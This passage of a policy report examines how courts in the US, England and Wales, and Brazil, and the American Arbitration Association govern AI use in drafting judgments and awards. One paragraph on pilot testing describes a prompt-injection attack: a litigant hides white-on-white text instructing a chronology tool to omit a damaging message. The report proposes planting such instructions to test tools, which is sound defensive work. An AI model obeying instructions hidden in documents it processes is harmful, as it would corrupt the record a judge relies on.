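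Both judges have since changed how their chambers work. Neals put his ban in writing and tightened his reviews. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printing rule is harder to evade than an office manual, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. But it would not have caught the invented plaintiffs and declarations, which a clerk could find only by comparing the draft with the case file. Both judges blamed the posting of an unreviewed draft, but neither describes a safeguard that would now keep such a draft off the docket.

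Wingate's replacement order also kept a citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned that citation in July 2025 (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate's letter to Grassley three months later does not mention the citation.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, gave the case to a different judge. It also cancelled a longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued against parts of the law in August 2025. Two of the three appeal judges called the proceedings a "botch job", while the third joined only the final paragraph, which gave the result. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

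The teachers, students and parents who had sued lost their protection, though they had not caused the errors. The blocked parts of the law take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refuses one, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so AI was not the only reason for the reversal. The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that the AI draft should not matter because Wingate had made his decision before the clerk produced it, as Star Herald's *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi’s anti-DEI law case* reports. The appeal judges could examine the original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky" to have it.

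### Guidance that judges may ignore

The federal judiciary was already preparing advice on AI when these orders came out. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had set up a task force of judges, court executives, technology staff and chambers staff earlier that year. On 31 July 2025, about a week after the two withdrawals, the office sent the task force's interim guidance to courts nationwide but did not publish the text. Outsiders know about the guidance mainly from a letter that the office's director, Robert Conrad, sent to Grassley in October.

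According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the task force warned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommended that they be extremely cautious about using AI for novel legal questions and independently verify all AI output, and it reminded them that they are accountable for any work done with AI's help. It recommended only that judges consider whether to disclose the use of AI and, if so, to whom. It also encouraged courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved AI tools.

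Conrad called these "general, non-technical suggestions", and the news site MeriTalk describes the guidance as voluntary. A judge who ignores it therefore breaks no rule. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot to draft an opinion and signs it after a quick read. The losing party can appeal if the opinion gets the law or the facts wrong, as with any opinion, but the guidance gives them no separate ground for complaint. They also can't read the guidance to see what the judge should have done. Some of the advice on computer security may be sensitive, but that would not justify withholding the advice on verification and disclosure.

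Judges Neals and Wingate issued their orders before the guidance existed, so their orders cannot show how well it works. But Neals's unwritten ban was stricter than anything Conrad describes, and the intern still used ChatGPT. Better advice would not have helped without a way to check whether people were following it.

By September 2026 the task force had 24 members, had identified more than 60 issues and had prepared 30 recommendations, including the July guidance. Its chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, gave these figures after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' national policymaking body, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The task force expected to present more recommendations over the following year, before the Judicial Conference considered them. The July guidance,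 which its drafters called temporary, could therefore remain in place for more than two years.

Some federal courts have given AI jobs in which mistakes are easier to correct. In the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of the previous year's appeals, often by hand, and the court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural and technical requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that the software alerts the clerk's office to a problem rather than rejecting the appeal, and the office then tells the person to correct the document and refile it.

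### What 112 judges reported

The fullest evidence on other federal judges comes from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, and they preferred products made for lawyers to general chatbots.

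About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of the judges, and another 15.7% did not know whether it had been offered. Three-quarters of the judges who were offered training attended, so lack of interest does not seem to be the main obstacle.

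These figures may not describe all federal judges well, because 390 of the judges surveyed did not reply. The true share of users would probably lie within nine percentage points of the survey's figure if those who replied were a random draw from the whole group, but judges chose whether to answer. Those who like AI may have found the survey more interesting, and those who use it may have been reluctant to disclose it so soon after Grassley's inquiry. The share of users in the full sample would be 14% if none of the 390 used AI and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine the true figure from the replies alone.

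The survey establishes that dozens of federal judges had used AI in their work, and that about 26 had no official policy four months after the guidance went out. Only six appeals judges replied, so it provides very little evidence about them. It also relies on what judges know about their own chambers. In June 2025, Neals could honestly have answered that he prohibited generative AI, even though his intern was using it.

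Inconsistent definitions are another problem. The survey counted the AI research features in Westlaw and Lexis as AI tools. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research products that have AI built in, which he considers unavoidable. Two judges with identical habits could therefore give different answers when asked whether they allow AI.

### California's rule that courts must choose

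California's Rule 10.430 requires every state court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it. According to a report by the task force that wrote the rule, included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), the first draft covered only courts that chose to permit generative AI. Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that a court that neither permitted nor prohibited it would not be covered, even if its staff were using it. The task force changed the wording to include such courts.

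The rule covers all use of generative AI by court staff, but it covers judges' use only for tasks other than deciding cases. A separate standard, 10.80, applies when judges use it to decide cases and gives them more discretion.

| | Federal interim guidance | California rule 10.430 | California standard 10.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Federal judges and staff | Court staff; judges' work other than deciding cases | Judges deciding cases |
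| Force | Voluntary | Courts must adopt a policy or ban generative AI | Says what judges "should" do |
| Verification | Verify all output independently | Take reasonable steps to verify and correct | The same, including for material that others prepare |
| Disclosure | Consider whether to disclose | Mandatory if AI output makes up the entire final work | Consider whether to disclose |
| Text open to the public | No | Yes | Yes |

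This division leads to an odd result. A California court's mandatory policy would apply to a clerk who did what Wingate's clerk did, but only the standard would apply to a judge who typed the same request into the same tool while working on the same order.

Six of the 19 responses to the public consultation asked for a complete ban on generative AI in adjudicative work such as writing opinions. The task force replied that the state's code of judicial ethics probably already prohibits judges from letting AI decide issues or write opinions for them, and that the courts' ethics committees should settle the details. The task force also found a ban hard to draft. One proposal would have barred AI from any task that might affect the substance of a decision, which would have ruled out trusted legal research products and possibly grammar checkers.

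The rule has weaknesses. Its disclosure duty applies only when a published work consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk could avoid it by rewriting one paragraph. The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves each court to decide who checks a draft and when. Courts also have considerable freedom over the rest of their policies. The Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) explains that they can copy the council's model policy, change it or prohibit generative AI altogether.

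Funding may give the council firmer control than the rule does, because a court can't spend a grant until it receives it, whereas it can adopt a policy and then neglect it. In April 2025 the council's technology advisory committee recommended 124 court projects for funding, but held back another 20 that involved AI until it could check that they fitted the task force's work.

Even so, a litigant in California knows that the court has either banned generative AI or adopted a policy that meets a published minimum. In federal court, the judge may have done neither, and the litigant has no reliable way to find out.

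### Why national rules stalled

Formal federal rules would bind every judge, but the most advanced proposal on AI covers the evidence that parties bring to court, not how judges research or write their judgments. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to opinions produced by machine learning when no expert witness testifies about them. If one side in a road accident case offered a program's estimate of a car's speed based on a video, for example, the judge could admit it only if it met the reliability tests that already apply to expert witnesses, including sufficient data and reliable methods.

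The judiciary published the proposal on 15 August 2025, invited comments until the following February and scheduled two public hearings. Two weeks earlier, it had sent the courts its guidance on judges' own use of AI without giving the public a chance to read it or comment on it.

By November 2026, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the judiciary's efforts to write rules for AI had stalled and officials were moving towards shelving the project. The reasons included the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking compared with the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. The evidence committee had been studying the subject since 2023, and developers have since replaced that year's models several times. AI is also hard to define, because a narrow definition soon becomes outdated and a broad one includes spellcheckers.

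Some useful rules would not need to define AI. For example, a rule could require judges to confirm that every authority cited in an order exists and supports the point it is cited for, whether it came from a chatbot, an intern or a clerk. The rule would cover future tools without amendment. It would also avoid arguments about whether AI caused a particular error, a question the judges in Johannesburg never settled.

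### Whether to leave the choice to each judge

Federal judges have good reason to resist instructions on how to do their work. The Constitution gives district and appeals judges life tenure to protect their decisions from pressure. Whoever controls their research tools could influence those decisions, even if the controller is an office of the judiciary rather than a ministry. England and Brazil accept some of that risk by approving tools centrally.

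Judges can also learn from trying tools that no committee has assessed. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews in which early adopters said they mostly used generative AI for low-risk tasks, such as finding ideas for speeches and transcribing meeting notes. A few had tried summarising documents, preparing questions for lawyers or drafting opinions after deciding the case themselves. A national rule written before these experiments might have banned useful work or approved dangerous uses.

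But other judges can learn from experiments only if they hear about the failures. Neals and Wingate both removed their faulty orders from public view, saying they wanted to stop people from relying on the drafts, but a court can mark an order as withdrawn and still leave it public. The federal task force is considering a website where courts could share their policies and uses of AI. The site would be more valuable if courts also shared their mistakes. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure space, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. Judges could then learn how a tool fails without anyone's case depending on it.

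Litigants bear most of the risk under the present arrangement, and they don't choose their judge. Two people with the same claim in the same courthouse might get different protection, because one judge requires a second clerk to check every draft and the other has no policy. Both faulty orders in 2025 came to light because a well-resourced party checked them. CorMedix had a large law firm, and Mississippi had its attorney general's office. A person without a lawyer would have been less likely to notice a false quotation, and might have assumed the judge was right.

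Leaving the matter to individual judges may not protect the judiciary's independence for long either, because Congress has a stronger argument for setting minimum standards if judges do not set their own. The fullest explanations of judges' AI use came after an inquiry by Senator Grassley, not through any public process of the courts. When he released them, he called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

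Judges have a much stronger case for discretion over which AI tools they use, and for which tasks, than over whether to verify the output. A judge does not need to be free to cite *Cousins* in order to decide a case freely, and a duty to look up every authority favours neither side. The judiciary could build part of that duty into the docket system, which its leaders are already discussing how to modernise, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. The automatic lookup that could screen lawyers' filings could also check judges' orders, and keep an order off the docket until someone had dealt with any citation it could not find.

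Such a check would probably have stopped both of Wingate's orders if each cited *Cousins*, even though the first was an unreviewed draft. The check could also search the cited decisions for quoted words, which might have caught some of the errors in the CorMedix opinion.

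## Approval of judges' AI tools in England and Wales and in Brazil

American federal judges mostly choose their own AI tools. The judiciary of England and Wales lets judges use only tools it has approved, and Brazil's courts must classify and register theirs under binding national rules. Both systems control tools before judges use them, and judges largely run both.

### The English position statement

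Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, set out the judiciary's approach on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Scottish Legal News' *England* reported four days later that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The judge must review, verify and approve any AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

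An approved tool must keep its data in the United Kingdom, protect it to the standard of products sold to businesses, and have web access switched off. Without web access, the tool cannot pass details of a confidential case to a search engine or copy a blog post into a summary. It also cannot look up judgments online, so unless the courts connected it to a legal database, it would have to answer legal questions from its training and might invent cases. The restriction therefore suits tasks for which the judge supplies the documents.

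Most of the judiciary's pilots have been of that kind. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists summarising, transcription, redaction, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents, and administrative work. The pilots also tested how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed.

The statement adds to guidance that the judiciary first issued in December 2023 and has since revised twice. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told* reports that the first version described generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool", and that senior judges called it the first step in a planned series. By the April 2025 version, judges had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* notes that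 the guidance covered that tool and applied to clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges. The October 2025 version expanded the advice on bias, hallucinations and confidentiality, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

Each version of the guidance replaced the one before, but the statement leaves the October 2025 version in force. The guidance is for people who use a tool, while the statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt. A judge needs to know both, because the statement rules out using a public chatbot for any question unless the judiciary has approved it. The guidance alone might suggest that a public chatbot is acceptable for questions that don't involve private information, since it warns judges not to enter such information into public AI tools.

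### A chronology builder from proposal to review

Suppose a company offers the courts a tool that turns a case file into a dated list of events. In the joiner's dispute, it would read the 140 messages and list perhaps 20 that matter, including the one in which the café's owner accepted a later date. The right-hand column below lists details that neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports.

| Step | What the judiciary has set out | What remains unspecified |
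|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New products and new uses need an assessment before they proceed | Who may propose a tool |
| Pilot | Controlled settings and lower-risk tasks first | How many cases, what error rate is acceptable, whether results become public |
| Assessment | A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues | The other members, any independent testing, a time limit |
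| Approval | Judges may use only approved tools | Whether approval covers one task or the whole product, whether the list is public |
| Use | The judge reviews, verifies and approves every output | What counts as verifying, whether the parties learn of it |
| Escalation | The steering group provides a route for concerns | Whether litigants can use it, who can suspend a tool |
| Review | The approach changes with technology and experience | Fixed dates, whether a supplier's update needs a new assessment |

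The most important gap is the acceptable error rate. If the tool caught each important message 99% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would catch all 20 in only 82% of cases, so nearly one chronology in five would be incomplete.

If a judge needs an hour to read the whole file and another half hour to write a chronology, using the tool and then reading the whole file for omissions saves at most half an hour. Comparing a few of the tool's entries with the original messages is quicker, but it catches only wrong dates, not omissions. The steering group therefore needs to decide how much of the file a judge must read before the group can know whether the tool saves time.

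A small pilot can also miss a rare but serious fault. If testers find no serious omission in 50 files, the true rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level). Testing on ordinary files also would not show whether the tool can be deliberately manipulated. A party could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the tool to leave out a damaging message. The risk is familiar enough that the full title of UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) refers to white text. To test for it, the pilot team would have to plant such instructions in the files.

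A pilot that measured only the time saved would miss all of these problems. A review reported in Jones (2026), *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that people evaluating AI in the justice system measure its efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Measuring that help for the chronology builder would mean asking litigants whether the list left out something they thought important.

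Once the tool is in use, judges need a way to report its faults. Under the existing guidance, a judge who accidentally discloses confidential information should contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, the judiciary's support staff (Today's Wills and Probate, *Judicial guidance on AI*). Dealing with omissions by the tool would instead require someone with the power to switch it off in every court, and a record of the cases in which judges had already relied on it.

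### Judges, the courts service and the ministry

The statement guides senior judges in their work with the Judicial Office, HM Courts and Tribunals Service (which runs the courts) and the Ministry of Justice (which funds them). The ministry has publicly accepted that the policy is for the judges to set. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards in December 2025, the minister Baroness Levitt replied, "The independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025).

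Ministers still have a strong influence on which tools judges are offered, and when. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that in June the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced AI tools for judges to tackle record backlogs. Scottish Legal News reported that the ministry planned to trial AI for analysing case material, legal research and identifying Crown Court cases ready for trial. Legal research and identifying cases ready for trial do not appear in Rose's list of the judiciary's pilots, published four months later. Rose's *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (2026) reports that another minister, Sarah Sackman, said in September that the government could not allow courts to stay "stuck in the analogue age" while City law firms used the latest AI.

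The steering group could presumably refuse a tool that the ministry wants, but any tool the judges want could still go unbuilt if the ministry declines to fund it. A tool that identifies cases ready for trial could affect which defendants wait longest, and the state is prosecuting those defendants. The judges' power to refuse a tool protects their independence only if they know how it selects cases and can still refuse it after a minister has announced it.

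### Brazil's binding rules

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration and discipline of every court except the Supreme Federal Court. A constitutional amendment created it in 2004. Its members include judges, prosecutors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. According to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026), this mixture prevents the judiciary from simply governing itself.

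The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced its 2020 AI rules, which predated the common use of generative AI. The new rules classify AI systems by how risky their uses are. They took effect 120 days after publication, and courts had 12 months from publication to adapt their existing systems.

| Risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Predicting reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour to justify a ruling; ranking people to assess their testimony; recognising emotions from biometric data; systems whose results nobody can revise | Ban |
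| High | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as crimes; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts | Registration before development, an impact assessment, regular audits |
| Low | Summaries, transcription, finding relevant precedents, drafting text on a judge's instructions | Registration before use, periodic review |

In Brazil, the chronology builder would probably count as low risk because it summarises documents. The court that built or bought it would itself classify the tool and register it on Sinapses, a national platform for storing, testing and auditing the courts' AI models. The court could then start using it. The CNJ would include it in a public list of the courts' AI systems, with a plain description and its risk class.

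Brazil therefore has national rules but mostly local approval. The CNJ's National Committee on AI sets the criteria for classifying risk and the protocols for audits, including audits before use "whenever possible", and it can change a tool's risk class. But a court needs the committee's prior permission only for high-risk facial recognition and biometric systems. If the chronology builder's supplier added a feature that marked which messages were more believable, the tool would be used to weigh evidence, which would make it high risk. The court would then need an impact assessment, whose conclusions it would have to publish.

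Some of Brazil's rules settle points that remain open in England. A court must report any harmful incident to the committee within 72 hours of identifying it. If an audit or monitoring finds that a system breaks the rules, the committee sets a deadline for correction. Every system must let the judge see the data it used and change its output. A court's internal system must also automatically record when anyone uses generative AI to help draft a decision.

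The line between high and low risk can depend on how a judge words a request. If the judge asks a model whether a contract bars a claim, the request is high risk because the model is applying the law to the facts. If the judge first decides that the contract bars the claim and then asks for a draft explaining why, the request is low risk. The two drafts might be identical, and only the prompts would show who had decided. But the CNJ wants the systems that courts buy to offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them. That protects confidential information, but an auditor might then know that a judge had used AI without knowing what the judge had asked.

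Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), object that decisive stages of judging still fall outside the resolution's controls. The low-risk class gives their objection some support because it includes tools that find precedents. These tools don't decide cases, but a judge is unlikely to follow a precedent that never appears in the results.

### What makes the Brazilian rules binding

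Birss's statement contains firm prohibitions, but the judiciary presents it as "expectations" for adopting, overseeing and reviewing AI. The CNJ issued its resolution under its legal powers over the courts, and the resolution sets numbered duties and deadlines and names a body to monitor them. If a system shows signs of violating fundamental rights, the bar association, prosecutors and certain other bodies have a right to see its impact assessment and to petition the committee for an audit. In England, a lawyer who suspected that an approved tool was omitting evidence could raise it in that case or complain to the judiciary, but neither account of the statement mentions a comparable right.

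The resolution is binding, but the committee monitors compliance "without disciplinary character". It can report a problem to the authority responsible for acting on it. The resolution also doesn't specify what should happen to a judgment if the judge drafted it with an unregistered tool, so a litigant who discovered the tool's use would still have to show why the judgment was wrong or unfair.

*IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports a survey that found AI in use in 94% of Brazilian judicial bodies, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies overall. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) describes how Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, agreed to move to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI for its huge and repetitive caseload. He worked out a procedure with his staff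 and says he constantly reminds them to check everything.

That habit protects litigants only where a judge insists on it. O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026) reports that a court in Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions someone had given the AI. Anyone who read the order before publication should have noticed them. A reader should also have caught the problems in the unreviewed drafts that reached the docket in New Jersey and Mississippi.

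Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). The other 94.5% aren't necessarily breaking the rules, because the CNJ's resolution, amended in 2026, lets judges decide whether to disclose AI use in a judgment and requires only an internal record of it (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). The share of AI-assisted drafts that courts record would be a better measure of compliance.

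Amazonas went further in July 2026, when the state court's 26 appellate judges approved a rule requiring judges and staff to declare any use of AI that influences the content of a decision. *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026) reports that they make the declaration in the court's case management system, and that anyone who omits it can face a warning or disciplinary proceedings. Spelling correction, translation and organisational summaries are exempt. The chronology builder's output might count as an organisational summary, even though a message missing from it could change the result.

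### Whether central approval beats individual choice

The best argument for central approval is that one competent team can test a tool better than thousands of judges can. Few judges have the time to run 50 files through a chronology builder, or the skill to test it by hiding white text in them. A national judiciary can also demand terms from a supplier that a single judge could not, and central approval gives litigants the same minimum protection whichever judge hears their claim.

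But an approved tool could still invent precedents. Under central approval, judges no longer choose the tool, but they still have to check each result. Approval may even make them less likely to check if they assume that an approved tool must be reliable.

Some judges and staff will use unapproved tools regardless of the rules, as Neals's intern did. An English judge whose approved tool cannot search the web might be tempted to open a public chatbot at home, where the courts' systems would not record it. A useful approved tool probably reduces this temptation more than another warning would.

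In Brazil, a judge may subscribe to a commercial AI system if the court offers none specifically trained and customised for the judiciary. The judge must complete training, must not use the system for high-risk tasks, and must tell the court about it. Sealed documents must be anonymised or effectively protected in some other way. These rules let judges use AI lawfully without waiting for their court to provide a system. But the court largely depends on the judge's honesty, because it cannot automatically record what happens on a private account.

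Slow approval makes private use more attractive. A steering group that took eight months, as the SRA did with Garfield.Law, might approve a model that its supplier was about to replace. Updates after approval are also risky, because a new version can make more errors than the old one, as happened with ChatGPT. A sensible compromise would be to decide quickly on low-risk tasks, then automatically repeat the pilot's tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Brazil's rules require courts to update the register with each relevant new version of a high-risk system, but an updated entry does not show that the new version works.

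Central approval can also leave a judiciary dependent on one supplier. If every English judge used Copilot Chat, Microsoft could change its price or behaviour for all of them at once. The requirements for security and British data storage may leave few alternatives. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe describe general tools from large technology companies as "only a first step" towards specialised tools under public control. Brazil's courts may use commercial tools only if the tools do not create technological dependence.

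Having public bodies build the tools does not remove this problem entirely. The CNJ discourages courts from developing a system that another court already has, which saves money but could spread one faulty tool across the country. Courts could reduce the risk by testing a second product, keeping their data in a portable format, and securing the right to delay an update.

### Who checks the judges

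In England, Birss both issued the statement and chairs the group that assesses tools and hears concerns about them. He was also due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November 2026. Giving one judge these roles makes decisions easier to coordinate, but a judge who has publicly supported a tool might be slow to recognise its faults.

The judiciary has involved outsiders when writing rules for people other than judges. Birss chaired the Civil Justice Council's working group on AI in court documents. According to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the group included representatives of barristers and solicitors and a lay representative. In October 2026 the council recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI to the court (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). Neither Rose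 nor Scottish Legal News mentions any outside members of the steering group, or an equivalent duty on judges to declare their use of AI.

Brazil gives outsiders a larger but still limited role. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak on the national committee but cannot vote. Outsiders have more power in the CNJ's full council, which can overturn the committee's decisions and includes members who are not judges. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders can also see audit and monitoring reports. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) nonetheless links impact assessment to the limits of judicial self-regulation.

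Giving the government a vote would be a poor solution because it is so often a party to cases. Lawyers also have an interest in which tools are approved, since a tool that makes cases quicker may reduce their fees. Lawyers and researchers could still challenge a bad approval, without a veto or a role in choosing the tools, if English observers could see the pilot results and the judiciary published a list of approved tools with their known error rates and any suspensions.

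Appeals cannot provide this check, because an appeal court examines one judgment at a time. If the chronology builder left out a crucial message in 20 cases, 20 appeals might correct the results without anyone noticing that the same tool had caused every error.

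## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle it instead of a court. The arbitrator's ruling, called an award, binds them. Courts will enforce it but seldom reconsider whether it was right.

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a leading provider of arbitration, opened a service in which AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the service began with low-value construction cases that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Several institutions had already published guidelines on AI, but Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as the first tool from a major institution to generate awards. Litigants in court may have a right to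 a human judge, but parties to an arbitration have agreed to do without the court, and the association relies on their further agreement to use the software.

### From filing to signature

Suppose the joiner and the café's owner had a contract that sent disputes to the American Arbitration Association. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the joiner files online, pays $2,500 and accepts the AI process. The owner then has 10 business days to accept it too. If the owner refuses, the association refunds the joiner and moves the case to ordinary arbitration. If both accept, the AI makes a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and finalises.

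Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with 10 business days for each round. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.

The software next summarises each side's claims, exhibits and authorities. The parties can confirm or edit these summaries, according to the service's web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. The software then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides can send the human arbitrator comments on it. If the timeline leaves out the message in which the owner accepted a later date, the joiner can point this out before the software analyses the issues.

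The parties see nothing more until the award is issued. The human arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues, gives feedback on its analysis of them, and then receives a draft award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical or arithmetical error, but not to reconsider the decision.

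### Training, testing and published results

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the models work from a defined set of sources and use retrieval. This should make invented cases rarer, though LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that used retrieval still hallucinated. Training on past awards should also make results more consistent, but it can repeat old mistakes. If arbitrators had regularly undervalued claims for delay, for example, the system's drafts would probably undervalue them too.

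A video in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* series describes a pilot programme in which arbitrators commented on how the software identified claims, weighed evidence and explained its analysis. The association also has an AI Governance Committee and evaluates the tool for reliability and bias. But the service's web page doesn't give the error rate, the number of completed cases or how often human arbitrators change the draft.

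The page claims that the service is 20% to 25% faster than ordinary arbitration and 35% to 45% cheaper. The American Arbitration Association (2025) published almost the same figures nearly four weeks before the service opened, and Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes them to early testing. They cannot have come from real awards, because the service had not issued any by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

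The association also told Bloomberg Government that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. The saving is 50% at the low end of those ranges and 40% at the high end, about twice the published figure. Under the rules, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, if everyone uses all the time allowed, not counting the parties' feedback stage. The shorter times therefore depend on the parties filing early.

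The $2,500 covers both the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. That is half the value of a $5,000 claim, although the award can require the loser to pay it. Because the price is fixed, a review that takes a day brings in no more money than one that takes an hour. Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, notes that single arbitrators typically handled these small disputes for a fixed fee anyway. The incentive to hurry therefore existed before the AI arbitrator, but having a finished draft makes it easier to rush.

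*Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a February presentation for the association, listed commercial cases as a planned extension of the service, and the association has since opened the service to them. The association expects to add consumer and employment disputes eventually. The rules set no limit on the subject or value of a dispute, so it can extend the service without amending them.

### What the parties can catch

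The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as the first level of human oversight. Their review is the most promising part of the design. In court, litigants usually discover that AI has misread their case only when they read the judgment, if at all. Here, two parties who know the facts and want opposite results check the summary before the software reasons from it. The joiner and the owner will each look for omissions that favour the other. Commenting at this stage also costs far less than suing over a finished award.

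The check covers what happened and what each side argued, but not the reasoning. If the software applies the wrong state's time limit, the parties will not know until the award is final, unless the human arbitrator notices first. A party without a lawyer may be able to correct a date but not a summary of the law.

The association could let both sides comment on the draft award. That would add time and tempt the losing side to reargue the whole case, so the association might limit comments to factual errors and cited authorities that do not exist or do not support the point they are cited for.

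### Awards that relied on AI without agreement

The parties had no such chance in a Montreal arbitration over a clinic's claim for millions against a public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, rejected the claim in August 2025. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the claimants then showed a court that many authorities in the award did not exist. Three references led to different judgments. According to the law firm Gluckstein, the arbitrator relied on only these three in his own reasoning, and all the others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

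On 22 April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026). Courts generally cannot review whether an award is right, but they can intervene over a fundamental breach of procedure, as Schafler, Howie and colleagues explain in *Superior Court of Québec* (2026). The judge relied on the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. According to Sookman (2026), parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to have that person make the decision. Jeanniot had instead "delegated part of his decision-making power" (judgment quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026).

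Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning and notes that the court did not ban arbitrators from using AI.

False citations are good evidence that nobody checked the sources, but weaker evidence that AI decided the case. An arbitrator could read the file, decide for the health authority, and only then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. The inference that AI decided the case was stronger here because the award rested on no other legal authority. The remedy was still hard on the health authority, which lost an award it may have deserved. In Johannesburg, Opperman could decide the case again on the real law, but a court that cannot review the merits of an award has to leave that to a new arbitrator.

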